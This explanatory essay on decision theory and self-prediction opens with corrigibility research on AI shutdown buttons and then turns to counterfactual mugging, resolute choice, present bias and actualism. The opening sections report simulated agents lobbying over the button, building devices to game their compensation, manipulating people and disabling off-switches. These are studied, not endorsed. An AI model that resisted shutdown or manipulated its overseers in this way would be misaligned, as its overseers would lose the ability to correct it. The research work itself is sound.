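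Self-prediction does matter when the system at risk is the agent itself. Holtman points out that the agent in the 2015 model cannot lose its utility function, which sits outside the world the agent acts on. The agent is certain that its second act will maximise $U$, so it has no reason to use resources to ensure this. Holtman attributes part of the negative result to this assumption. I don't expect the assumption to explain the machinery case, because the machinery is a separate system that the agent's forecast of its own acts does not cover.

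The correction can also be undefined. If the agent becomes certain that the button will be pressed, its expected utility given no press is zero divided by zero, a danger Armstrong noted in 2010. This problem comes from predicting the press rather than the later act. Holtman's simulated agent ran into it routinely because it could foresee the press exactly. When the simulator replaced the undefined value with zero, the agent went back to lobbying.

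Finally, $U_S$ is hard to write down. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped every machine at once, but dismantling what it had built might take days.

### What later proposals assume about the later act

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extends indifference from shutdown to any change of goal. The signal for the change passes through a random device that almost always lets it through but has a minute chance of blocking it for good. When the agent's utility function changes from $u$ to $v$, its new utility is

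$$v-E(v\mid u\to v)+E(u\mid u\to u)$$

plus constants from earlier changes. Here $u\to v$ means that the signal got through and $u\to u$ that the device blocked it. Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely for $u$ before the change and purely for $v$ after it, and gains nothing by hastening or preventing the change.

The drawback is that the agent plans for a later self it does not expect to have. Suppose it can gain 5 units of $u$ now or 6 units later, and knows that its goal will have changed to $v$ by then. It waits and gets neither. It correctly predicts what it will do, but the term $E(u\mid u\to u)$ rewards it for what it would have done if its goal had stayed the same.

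A forum post, *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, examines a repair for the news problem. A hidden mechanism very occasionally holds the button up or forces it down, and the agent's utility counts only those rare cases. Pressing or guarding the button makes no difference in those cases, so the agent has no reason to do either. The agent also puts off important decisions until it has seen the button, which makes sense only if it expects to use that information well, as in Good's theorem. The post identifies two faults, neither of which involves that expectation. The agent will accept bad bets, because it acts as if the button's state were unrelated to what people intended. It also has a reason to manipulate people who might try to destroy it after the button fails to work.

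Holtman's own correction makes the self-prediction explicit. The agent's reward function is part of the world and can change. The agent predicts each later act from the reward function it will have then, but judges the results by the one it has now. When the button is pressed, the correction equals the value of continuing from that state with the normal reward function, minus the value of continuing with the shutdown one. The correction does not condition on the absence of a press, so it is defined even when a press is certain.

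Holtman compared the uncorrected and corrected agents in the car factory at five levels of lobbying power. The uncorrected agent lobbied at every level, and the corrected agent never did. Holtman also tested a gamble that doubled output for one step if the agent won, but stopped output and pressed the button if it lost. An agent with a correction modelled on the 2015 formula gambled even with a 30 per cent chance of winning, while Holtman's agent refused at any chance below 50 per cent.

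Holtman proves that the design meets the five conditions, provided that the world is not too hostile and the agent keeps its reward function. But in one simulation the agent did not keep it, giving up its correction in return for six extra petrol cars, though it had refused to do so for four. The simulated agent also predicts the future by running an exact copy of its world, which guarantees that it predicts its own actions correctly.

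An explicit forecast gives the agent something new to exploit. In another simulation, the agent could build a device that would slow the factory down only if its reward function were the pure shutdown one. The real agent keeps its combined function, so the device operates only in the imagined future whose value the correction subtracts. Lowering that value raises the agent's compensation. The agent built the device and then lobbied for the button to be pressed earlier. Holtman addresses this by placing the imagined agent's goal outside the imagined world, where no device can detect it.

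Other proposals don't rely on compensating the agent. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* divides the agent into two expected-utility maximisers with different goals, which must agree on every act, so that the agent keeps its ability to switch goals after the button is pressed. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Together with other conditions, this implies that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. The agent no longer weighs its chances of being shut down, but it must still predict what it would do and achieve in the time available. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) objects that very unlikely events could then dominate the agent's choices.

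Hudson's alternative lets the agent freely reject any change to its goal, but rewards it for accepting. The reward for an act is the value the agent predicts the act would have under the original goal if the agent rejected changes, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if the agent accepts them. The agent considers only the reward for the current step. Suppose that carrying on has a value of 10, disabling the off-switch reduces that value by 1, and the bonus is 0.1.

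| Act | Rejects changes | Accepts changes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 10.1 |
| Disable the switch | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent leaves the switch alone and accepts changes. The predicted value of 10 includes its later acts, which Hudson specifies as those that would be best for the original goal, even though the agent will actually have the transformed goal. Hudson proves that the same acts are best for both goals until a signal to change arrives, apart from the choice to accept or reject changes. The proof requires that the world respond in the same way whichever goal the agent has.

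This removes the gap in the earlier illustration. The same prediction goes into both columns, so the agent prefers to accept changes by a margin of 0.1 whether it puts $q$ at 0.5 or at 1. Hudson notes that this holds however inaccurate the prediction is. But an inaccurate prediction can still affect the choice between rows. An agent that wrongly predicted 7 from leaving the switch alone and 8 from disabling it would disable the switch. It would then be willing to accept changes, but they could no longer reach it.

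Hudson also identifies a different problem with the 2015 proposal than the paper does. On Hudson's account, the agent has an incentive to manipulate its own beliefs so that it expects high utility just before shutdown. In the example of the coin and the arm, the agent's beliefs stay accurate and it manipulates the button instead. The transformation guards against manipulated beliefs by giving the reward after the agent chooses an act but before it carries the act out.

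Hudson proposed learning the predicted values from experience when an agent is too complex for an exact calculation, and tested this in two small grid worlds. In the first, the agent was supposed to disable an improper shutdown signal and obey a proper one. The transformed agent usually did so, and the alternatives almost never did. In the second, where picking certain fruit led to a change of goal, the transformed agent came closest to the intended behaviour, although a large reward for accepting changes also worked well.

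## Choosing a whole plan at once

The buyer needs a forecast of tomorrow's choice only if she leaves that choice until tomorrow. She could instead choose a complete policy today by comparing all the options: buying now, declining now, and the four policies that begin with waiting. The best policy is still to wait and buy only in the good case, but the calculation does not use $q$.

Savage objected to "Look before you leap" because a whole life offers too many policies to compare, but the buyer has only six. She must also be able to follow the policy she picks. A policy can make an act depend only on what the agent will have learned by the time it acts. In Spohn's example, a man has lost his glasses. The ideal rule would be to look in the office if he left them there and in the fridge if he left them there, but he can't follow it because he doesn't know where he left them.

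### When a plan and separate choices agree

Let $\pi$ be a policy for what to do after waiting, and $\pi(e)$ the act it fixes after the percept $e$. The buyer's policy has the expected utility

$$EU(\pi)=\sum_e P(e)\sum_o P(o\mid e,\pi(e))\,U(o)$$

Each percept contributes one term, and the term for $e$ contains only the act that follows $e$. The best policy therefore consists of the best act after each percept. An agent who waits for the percept, conditionalises on it and then takes the best act does what the best policy specifies. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) uses a decomposition of this kind to show that expected-utility maximisers stay content with their original plans.

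The formula assumes that what the agent would do after one percept makes no difference to what happens after another. That assumption may be false if somebody can predict the agent.

### Counterfactual mugging

A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent 10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows the rules and trusts the predictor, and the coin has landed heads. Paying now costs 100 and brings in nothing. But before the toss, the policy of paying had an expected value of $\tfrac12(-100)+\tfrac12(10{,}000)=4{,}950$, and refusing had an expected value of 0. The payoff after tails depends on $\pi(\text{heads})$, so the agent can no longer find the best policy by working on one percept at a time.

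Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed a decision procedure that pays in the mugging. The agent is an algorithm $S$ that knows its own source code and receives a string $X$ containing all its memories and observations. It treats the world as a program that runs $S$ as one of its parts, and works out what would happen in that program for each output $S$ might return for $X$. In the mugging, the program runs $S$ on heads to see whether the agent pays. On tails, it runs the predictor, which examines $S$ to determine what it would have returned on heads. The procedure is updateless because the agent still gives each case a weight of one half after seeing the coin land heads.

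Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. If its prediction is right with probability $r$ whichever policy the agent has, paying is worth $5{,}000r-50$ and refusing is worth $5{,}000(1-r)$, so paying is better whenever $r$ is above 50.5 per cent. Dai assumes that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" will estimate how closely the prediction follows the agent's output, and treats its design as an open problem.

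An updateless agent still responds to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent earns a score for the accuracy of the probabilities it announces before each draw. The best policy is to announce the share of red among the balls that remain, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. Conditionalisation gives the same numbers. The two methods differ only when the agent's response to one observation affects outcomes in other situations.

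*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) defends choosing policies with a case of blackmail. A researcher has read an agent's source code and can predict what it will do. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least 150 million dollars unless the agent pays 100 million, but will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, causal decision theory recommends paying, because 100 million is less than 150 million. An agent whose policy is to refuse never receives the demand. Causal decision theory would itself recommend building such an agent, if applied before the researcher had read the code. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that agents should "act as they would have precommitted to act", without needing a special device to bind themselves.

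They also argue more generally that an agent choosing among policies cannot do worse than one choosing act by act, and sometimes does better, because it can always pick the policy of doing whatever looks best after each observation. The argument resembles Good's, but "better" here means higher expected value in advance. Suppose that, with probability $\varepsilon$, the researcher misjudges an agent that would refuse and releases the virus anyway. Refusing then costs $150\varepsilon$ million on average, which is less than the 100 million that paying costs so long as $\varepsilon$ is below 2/3. Yet an agent that does face the virus loses 50 million more by refusing than by paying, and it knows this when it refuses.

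### The absent-minded driver

A plan can also conflict with separate choices when nobody is predicting anything. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described the standard example in 1997. A driver must leave a motorway at the second of two exits to get home. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one, so his policy has to treat them alike. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, his expected payoff is

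$$(1-p)\cdot 0+p(1-p)\cdot 4+p^2\cdot 1=4p-3p^2$$

This is highest at $p=2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Always leaving would give him 0, and always continuing would give him 1.

Suppose he adopts the best plan and later finds himself at an exit. Under that plan he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first. If he now recalculates, on the assumption that the probability he picks will apply at both exits, continuing with probability $p$ is worth

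$$\tfrac35(4p-3p^2)+\tfrac25(4-3p)$$

This is highest at $p=1/3$, so he wants to change his plan. But a driver who used 1/3 on every trip would average a payoff of only 1. The new calculation counts the second exit twice, once as a result of continuing past the first and again as the place where he may already be.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in the same year that the driver controls only his choice at the exit in front of him, and should take his behaviour at the other one as given. If he expects to continue there with probability 2/3, continuing and leaving are each worth 8/5 now, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. This calculation requires him to predict his own behaviour, and most predictions would give him a reason to act against them. If he expects always to continue, leaving is worth 2 and continuing only 1. If he expects always to leave, continuing is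 worth 4 and leaving is worth 0. Only a prediction of 2/3 avoids this problem. Choosing a policy also gives 2/3, without any prediction, but he still has to randomise as planned at an exit where he sees no benefit in doing so.

### Resolute choice

In a 1990 book, Edward McClennen argued that an agent should adopt the best plan and then carry it out because it adopted that plan, which he called resolute choice. In a passage that Greene (2013) quotes in *Rationality and Success*, McClennen described his case as a brief for "rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability". He objected that the standard theory makes some agents do badly because they are rational and can foresee their own later choices. Choosing with this foresight is known as sophisticated choice.

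One of Jaffray's examples, with figures added here, shows how this can happen. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red, whose chance they know, than on black. Such a person can accept a ticket now or wait for a coin toss:

- The ticket pays 1 for certain, plus 100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. The coin makes her chance of the 100 exactly one third, whatever the urn contains.
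- If she waits and the coin lands heads, she can either bet on red for 100, or take 2 for certain plus 100 if the ball is black. After tails she has the same choice with yellow in place of black.

Waiting and then betting on black after heads and yellow after tails pays 1 more than the ticket in every case. But once she has seen the coin, she would be betting on a single colour of unknown frequency. If she dislikes unknown odds enough to give up the extra 2, she will bet on red instead. Because she foresees this, she values waiting at about 33.3 and the ticket at about 34.3, so she accepts the ticket, even though it is certain to leave her worse off than a plan she could have followed. A resolute chooser waits and keeps to the plan.

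This agent does not maximise expected utility, so a defender of the standard theory can blame her attitude to unknown odds. The defender cannot give that reply in the mugging and blackmail cases, where the agent has ordinary preferences throughout.

### The toxin puzzle

All these arguments assess a plan on the assumption that the agent will carry it out. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a case where this is hard to assume. A billionaire will pay an agent a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money will arrive hours before she is due to drink, and she can keep it whether she drinks or not. Under the rules, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), she may not hire a hypnotist or arrange outside incentives to make herself drink.

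Most people would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars, so tonight the plan of intending to drink the toxin and then drinking it looks excellent to an agent. But the money depends on what she intends tonight, so tomorrow afternoon drinking will only make her ill. If she foresees that she won't drink, she cannot sincerely intend to, and she gets nothing. According to *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that an ordinary rational agent could not form the intention just by making a decision.

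The buyer's plan is easier to follow because, once she learns which case holds, the planned act is also the best one available. She would fail to follow it only through error or a change of heart, but planning does not prevent errors. A buyer who planned to choose correctly on 20 occasions, and did so on 12, cannot make $q=1$ by adopting the same plan again.

If the formula allows for the agent failing to carry out its policy, it again needs a self-prediction, now $P(b\mid\pi,e)$, the probability of the act $b$ given the policy $\pi$ and the percept $e$. The usual way of choosing a policy sets this probability to 1 for the planned act and 0 for every other act. In counterfactual mugging with a perfect predictor, an agent that has resolved to pay but gives only probability $q$ to doing so should value its resolution at $4{,}950q$.

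### Whether resolve is a reason

McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier hold that drinking the toxin is rational. On their view, a rational agent deliberates in the way that best serves her concerns. An agent who keeps to plans she did well to adopt will get the million, while one who always takes the best act will not. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both philosophers' accounts of how rationally forming an intention relates to rationally acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anyone who finds it absurd to drink will count the theory's conclusion against it.

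Michael Bratman gives plans a more limited authority. He thinks there is rational pressure to keep to a plan that has nothing wrong with it, and that an agent should consider how she will view her choice once the plan is complete. This supports sticking to a plan to save for retirement despite the temptation each month to spend the money, because the saver would regret giving in. It gives little support to drinking the toxin, since by evening the drinker would probably wish she hadn't.

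A past decision may not bind an agent by itself. Ferrero's *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow* (2006) discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sworn to stop. Back at the table, the gambler finds that his resolution is now only a memory and that nothing prevents him from playing. Ferrero argues that saying "I have a reason to do this because I decided to" merely restates the problem. McClennen himself conceded in 1997 that a resolute agent seems able to perform "another act of will that undoes the former resolve".

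According to Ferrero, decisions work because the reasons for them usually last, so an agent can rely on her memory of having thought the matter through instead of doing it again. This would justify a fairly high $q$ for the buyer, whose reasons will be the same tomorrow, but not for the toxin drinker, whose reason to drink disappears at midnight. People do carry out their intentions remarkably often. Ferrero quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that nobody would get wet feet if weather forecasts were as reliable as predictions based on what people say they intend. But this reliability is a reason to estimate $q$ from people's records, which would seldom give a value of exactly 1.

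### Agents built to comply

Dai, like Soares and Fallenstein, is designing agents and so can answer the question of motivation differently. The programmer writes an algorithm that finds the best policy, looks up the current observation in it and performs the act listed there. The agent never checks whether it would now prefer a different act, so $q=1$ by construction, as in the shutdown-button model.

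To pick the right policy, the programmer still has to estimate how the machine will behave, because it may not work as designed. If it sometimes performs the wrong act, the best policy to give it may differ from the one that would be best if it made no mistakes, just as waiting is not best for a buyer who chooses correctly only 60 per cent of the time.

### Cooperation among selves

McClennen also described resolute choice as a "cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that such a plan has to be defensible both when the agent makes it and when she acts on it. Changing plans uses up resources that she values at both times, so her later self may have its own reason to follow the original plan.

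Jaffray asks why the selves should cooperate, since the natural prediction in game theory is that they won't. He answers that the selves of one person share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. He then assumes that they can cooperate to some extent, and studies how much cooperation is enough. A plan is dominated if another plan does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. If each self agrees only to choose acts that belong to some undominated plan, the agent will not pay to return to a position it has already held, or pay to avoid information. This does not guarantee a good result overall, because acts that each belong to some undominated plan can combine into a dominated one.

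Ruling that out requires later selves to follow recommendations from earlier ones. Assuming that they will is the same as assuming $q=1$, except that the assumption now applies to several selves. It is more plausible when every self gains from the arrangement when it has to act. The toxin drinker's later self is glad to have the million, but it already has the money when it has to drink, so it gains nothing by drinking.

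### Spohn on being decided early

Spohn had argued for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem since 1976, and accepted the usual excuse that the problem rewards irrationality. He later came to think that it must be "poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality". His new argument keeps the causal theory but treats the agent's decision as separate from the act and early enough to cause both the act and the prediction. The predictor foresees what the agent will do by observing the agent's consistent rationality. Deciding to take one box therefore causes the million to be there, so a causal theorist should decide that way.

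Spohn doesn't treat every correlation as a reason to act. If a gene caused both the desire to smoke and lung cancer, and smoking were harmless, he would tell a person with the desire to smoke. If the desire itself caused the cancer, he would say a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. He thinks Newcomb's problem resembles the second case, because the agent's own state of mind causes both the act and the prediction. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox* replies to Spohn and also recommends taking one box, but reaches that conclusion by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model.

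The agent seems to start deliberating only in front of the boxes, after the prediction has been made, and Spohn allows that this may be the weak part of his account. He suggests that deliberation can reveal a commitment the agent has had all along, just as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. The toxin puzzle fits his account better, because the billionaire asks for an early decision. Spohn's agent decides before midnight to drink the toxin, and drinks it the next day without further thought.

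He can say this because he defines being decided to include the intention to maintain the decision and to refuse to reconsider it. By this definition, an agent that expects to decide the same matter again has not yet decided it, and $q$ is 1, or very close to it, for anyone who has really decided. The remaining uncertainty is about whether she has. An agent who has broken resolutions before may sincerely think that she is decided and be wrong, and the predictor may know that she is wrong.

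### Which earlier beliefs should judge the plan

An agent that chooses policies must also choose a time from which to judge them. In counterfactual mugging, paying is worth 4,950 just before the toss and −100 just after it. Greene proposes "inceptive maximization", which recommends the plan that would have had the highest expected value at the beginning. He concedes that consulting how things stood in the past may seem bizarre, but defends the rule by arguing that those who follow it tend to be more successful.

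The plan an agent chooses can depend heavily on when it chooses. Soares and Fallenstein describe a causal decision theorist that is about to be copied and then play a game against its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but either would do better still by defecting while the other cooperates. Before the copying, the agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, since the copy will inherit the change. Just afterwards, with the same preferences and the same opportunity, it would leave itself alone, because it can no longer affect what the copy does.

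They then change the blackmail case so that the researcher obtains the agent's original code before the agent can rewrite itself. Refusing would still be the better policy, because the researcher can work out from that code whether the agent will bind itself to refuse. But the agent, reasoning causally, treats the researcher's prediction as beyond its influence. If it is sure the researcher will predict that it pays, it expects to lose 100 million if it stays as it is and 150 million if it binds itself to refuse, so it would pay 49 million to avoid being changed. Judging policies from the first moment of its existence does not help, because the original code was already fixed by then. Soares and Fallenstein instead have the agent reason as if it were choosing the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, but they say nobody has yet formalised this idea satisfactorily.

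A commenter on Dai's post suggested starting even earlier, with the agent's creator. The agent would do whatever its creator would have put in a complete lookup table when writing the code, given enough time and computing power. Another reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory.

Going further back also means relying on someone who knew less. A policy can specify a response to each thing the agent might learn, but only if its author thought of the possibility and gave it a sensible probability. Suppose the agent in the mugging once believed, through a mistake in its reasoning, that the coin had a 99.5 per cent chance of landing heads. Given that belief, paying is worth −49.5 and the agent should refuse. If it corrects the mistake, paying is worth 4,950. If it then uses everything it now knows, including how the coin landed, paying is worth −100. The agent has to use some of its later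 knowledge and ignore the rest, and the instruction to follow the best earlier plan does not specify which knowledge to use. In Dai's design the programmer settles this by listing the possible worlds and giving each one a weight, but the buyer has nobody to do this for her.

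## Predicting one's later choices from one's later preferences

A buyer who adopts a plan today may want something else tomorrow, when she has to carry it out. A sophisticated chooser therefore predicts tomorrow's choice much as she would predict another person's. She works out what she will prefer then, assumes that she will act on that preference, and picks the best act available today given that prediction.

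If the buyer's preferences stay the same, she predicts that she will buy in the good case and decline in the bad one, so $q=1$. But suppose she knows that after a day of thinking about the purchase, she will value owning it by 100 more than she does today. In the bad case, buying is worth −85 by today's preferences, but tomorrow she will value it at 15 and declining at −5, so she will buy no matter what she learns. Waiting is therefore worth only 5 by today's preferences, and she should buy now.

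### Naive and sophisticated agents

Preferences often change predictably because people give extra weight to whatever is immediate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice, experiments suggest that people and other animals often prefer the larger and later of two rewards while both are far off, then switch to the smaller one as it comes close. *Sophisticated present bias* explains a common model of this, in which an agent applies an ordinary discount for each period of delay and an extra discount to anything not due today. A sophisticated agent knows that she will apply the extra discount again tomorrow, while a naive agent plans as if she won't.

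Suppose the buyer has bought, has learned that she is in the bad case, and has three days to cancel. If she never cancels, she will eventually lose 80. The paperwork for cancelling gets harder each day, equivalent to a loss of 6 today, 9 tomorrow and 15 on the last day. She counts any loss that does not fall today at half its size and applies no other discount.

| Costs as they seem on | Cancel on day 1 | Cancel on day 2 | Cancel on day 3 | Never cancel |
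|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 40 |
| Day 2 | – | 9 | 7.5 | 40 |
| Day 3 | – | – | 15 | 40 |

Both kinds of agent can solve this decision tree by backward induction, starting from the last choice. The naive buyer uses today's preferences throughout. By those preferences, cancelling on day 3 is better than not cancelling (7.5 against 40), and cancelling on day 2 is better than leaving it until day 3 (4.5 against 7.5). So she waits today, expecting to cancel on day 2 (4.5 against 6). But when day 2 arrives, cancelling costs 9 and another delay seems to cost only 7.5. She delays again and ends up paying 15.

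The sophisticated buyer predicts each later choice from the preferences she will have at that point. On day 3 she will cancel, because 15 is less than 40. Given that, on day 2 she will delay, because 7.5 is less than 9. If she waits today, she will end up cancelling on day 3, which seems to cost 7.5, so she cancels now for 6. The two buyers have the same preferences on every day and differ only in what they expect themselves to do later.

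Few people seem to reason as the sophisticated buyer does. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, an experiment on people whose preferences change over time, found that most were either naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and that very few were sophisticated. Someone predicting her own behaviour should therefore be careful about assuming that her later selves will be good at predicting their own future behaviour.

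### Why a plan one will not follow is not an option

On day 1, the buyer would most prefer to cancel on day 2. The sophisticated buyer rejects this plan because she knows she won't follow it. If she doesn't cancel on day 1, she will cancel on day 3, even if she tells herself on day 1 that she will do it on day 2. Her choice is therefore between cancelling on day 1 and cancelling on day 3.

If the buyer is someone who sticks to plans, a correct forecast of her choices will include that fact, and cancelling tomorrow becomes a real option. She and the resolute chooser disagree about cases in which the evidence shows that she will not stick to the plan, where the resolute chooser says that she still could.

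She can also change what she will be able or willing to do. By her preferences on day 1, being forced to cancel tomorrow would save her 1.5, so she would pay up to that much today for a device that forced her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. An everyday example is a savings scheme that takes money from each month's pay and requires a month's notice to leave. The naive buyer would pay nothing for such a device because she already expects to cancel tomorrow.

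### What backward induction has to assume

The sophisticated buyer needs to know her later preferences to predict what she will choose. Suppose she thinks that, with probability $r$, she will no longer apply the extra discount tomorrow, and so will compare 9 with 15 and cancel. Waiting then seems to cost $4.5r+7.5(1-r)$, which is less than 6 if $r$ is above one half. A sophisticated agent who is unsure what she will want may therefore wait, just as a naive one does.

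She also has to assume that she will act rationally on those preferences, which is the assumption that gave $q=1$ in the original problem. If she might misread the evidence or press the wrong button, she cannot predict what she will do from her preferences alone.

Her later beliefs also matter. She predicts that she will delay on day 2 because she expects to be sure then that she will cancel on day 3. If on day 2 she gave herself even a 5 per cent chance of never cancelling, she would expect a loss of about 9.1 from delaying, compared with 9 from cancelling immediately, so she would cancel that day. To predict what she will do tomorrow, she therefore has to predict what she will then expect to do the day after. A longer decision tree would add more layers of prediction.

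Finally, she needs a rule for ties. If cancelling on day 2 cost 7.5, she would be indifferent that day between cancelling and delaying. Today, waiting would seem to cost 3.75 if she cancelled on day 2 and 7.5 if she delayed. Whether to wait therefore depends on how she will break the tie, which her preferences do not settle.

This problem is harder when neither of two options is better and they are not equally good either. A small bonus for one option would break an ordinary tie, but it might not settle this kind of choice. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from John Broome, God has told Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain, and Abraham cannot rank obeying God against saving Isaac. He will still be unable to rank them at the foot of the mountain, so he cannot predict from his preferences whether he will turn back. Yet turning back there is worse than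 never setting out, because by then he will have damaged his son's trust in him.

### The centipede game

Even an agent who grants all these assumptions at the start may have reason to drop them partway through. Robert Rosenthal described the standard example, now known as the centipede game, in 1981. In a short version, Ann and Bob take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
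|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 5 |

Bob would stop at move 4, since 6 is more than 5. Ann would therefore stop at move 3, Bob at move 2, and Ann at move 1. They end up with 2 and 1, although both would have done much better by passing every time.

The difficulty is that Bob gets to move only if Ann has passed, and according to the argument a rational Ann would have stopped. If he now thinks she is more than one third likely to pass again, he does better to pass, because he expects to get 6 if she passes and 3 if she doesn't, compared with 4 for stopping. Ann can foresee this, and if she thinks Bob is more than one third likely to pass, she does better to pass at move 1. Her reason to stop depended on Bob still believing she was rational after she had done something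 he thought irrational. Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden argued in 1989 that this is why the players are not entitled to use the backward induction argument.

One defence treats an unexpected move as a slip. Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975 that players have a small probability of making a mistake at each point, independently of their other mistakes. Bob would then learn nothing about Ann's later choices from her first one, so he would stop as planned. This explanation is plausible for one pass but less so for a long run of passes, which would look deliberate.

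Robert Aumann gave a different defence in 1995. He proved that if it is common knowledge that the players would be rational at every point, including those they never reach, they will play as backward induction predicts. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) But the theorem concerns what the players know before play begins. If Ann passed, Bob would learn that something he thought he knew was false, and the theorem does not cover what he should believe then.

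In 1998 Aumann showed that the centipede game needs only common knowledge that players choose rationally at the points they actually reach, which is a weaker assumption. If play reached move 4, Bob would stop there, and Ann would have passed at move 3 knowing that this would leave her 1 worse off. So play does not reach move 4, and the same reasoning rules out moves 3 and 2. Passing is therefore incompatible with what the players know. But this still helps Ann little if she suspects that passing would change Bob's mind about her.

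The same problem can arise within one person. By backward induction, the sophisticated buyer should cancel on day 1. Suppose she waits instead, and on day 2 takes this as a sign that she is less reliable than she thought. If her doubts about day 3 are strong enough, she will cancel on day 2, which is the best outcome by her day 1 preferences. But then waiting was sensible, so it gives her no reason to doubt herself. Without that doubt, she delays until day 3, and waiting was a mistake after all. She can escape this circle by treating the lapse as an isolated slip, but she would have to learn from her record whether her lapses are isolated.

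### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers dispute whether forecasts of this kind affect what an agent ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the standard example to a 1978 essay by Holly Smith, who then published as Holly Goldman. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If he accepts and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If he declines, the student will find a mediocre reviewer and get a second-rate job. If he accepts and writes nothing, the student will get no job. He can write the review, but if he accepts, he will freely choose not to. Let the three outcomes be worth 10, 4 and 0.

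Actualists hold that what he ought to do depends on what he would actually do afterwards, so he ought to decline. Possibilists hold that it depends on what he could do, so he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. If he will write the review with probability $w$, accepting has an expected value of $10w$. An actualist who goes by expected value says he should accept only if $w$ is above 0.4, while a possibilist says he should accept even if $w$ is 0.01.

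Both sides can agree that Procrastinate can accept and, once he has accepted, can write. It may also be true that nothing he could want or intend today would get him to write tomorrow. Smith came to think that an agent is able, in the sense that matters, to do something later only if wanting to do it now would lead him to do it. The sophisticated buyer counted her options this way. Possibilists think an act is still an option for an agent if only his unwillingness would keep him from doing it.

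Possibilism awkwardly implies that an agent can be obliged to take a step that will lead to disaster. Raising the stakes for the student does not change the verdict. Possibilists answer that Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to accept and a conditional obligation to decline, given that he is not going to write. They can also explain why a friend should tell him to decline. In Fred Feldman's example, hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, but the child always does the opposite of what he is told. We should tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right.

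Christopher Woodard presses the objection with a case of self-interest, closer to the buyer's. Smith, who is afraid of flying, could buy a plane ticket and enjoy the trip, but if she buys the ticket she will not board. It is hard to believe that she should buy it anyway. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, accepts that moral and prudential cases work alike and holds that what matters in both is what the agent can control. But someone who wants the best expected result would waste the price of a ticket by following this advice.

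Possibilists object that actualism excuses people too easily. It frees Procrastinate from a duty to help because he is the sort of person who would not do it. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could refrain on both days. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one today. But possibilism can excuse bad character too. Andy will give his spare money to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which bores him. Since he could play video games tonight and still give the money, possibilism permits the games, even though he will then keep the money for himself.

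### Views between the two

The actualists Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter hold that what an agent ought to do depends on which options are being compared. Procrastinate ought to accept and write when the options are complete courses of action, but he ought to decline when the options are only accepting and declining. Jackson and Pargetter must therefore deny that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Procrastinate cannot meet both obligations, but if he did accept and write, he would never have been obligated to decline. Critics object that the view does not settle which obligation he should act on.

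Securitists take as given only what the agent cannot now control. Smith's example of a driver in a tunnel shows why an agent should not take her present failings as given. The driver is stuck behind a slow truck. Changing lanes is illegal, but she is about to do it anyway, without accelerating. Given that she will change lanes, it would be safer to accelerate. Given that she will not accelerate, it would be better to stay in her lane. If she follows both pieces of advice, she accelerates in her lane and hits the truck. She should choose her lane and speed together, and predict only what comes later.

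Douglas Portmore's version of securitism gives Procrastinate different advice depending on how well his resolutions hold. Suppose the chance that he will write is 0.2 if he accepts casually, as he usually does, but 0.7 if he accepts with a firm intention to write. Extended to probabilities, securitism implies that he should accept with the firm intention, which is worth 7, even though accepting casually is worth only 2. If no present intention would raise the chance above 0.4, he should decline.

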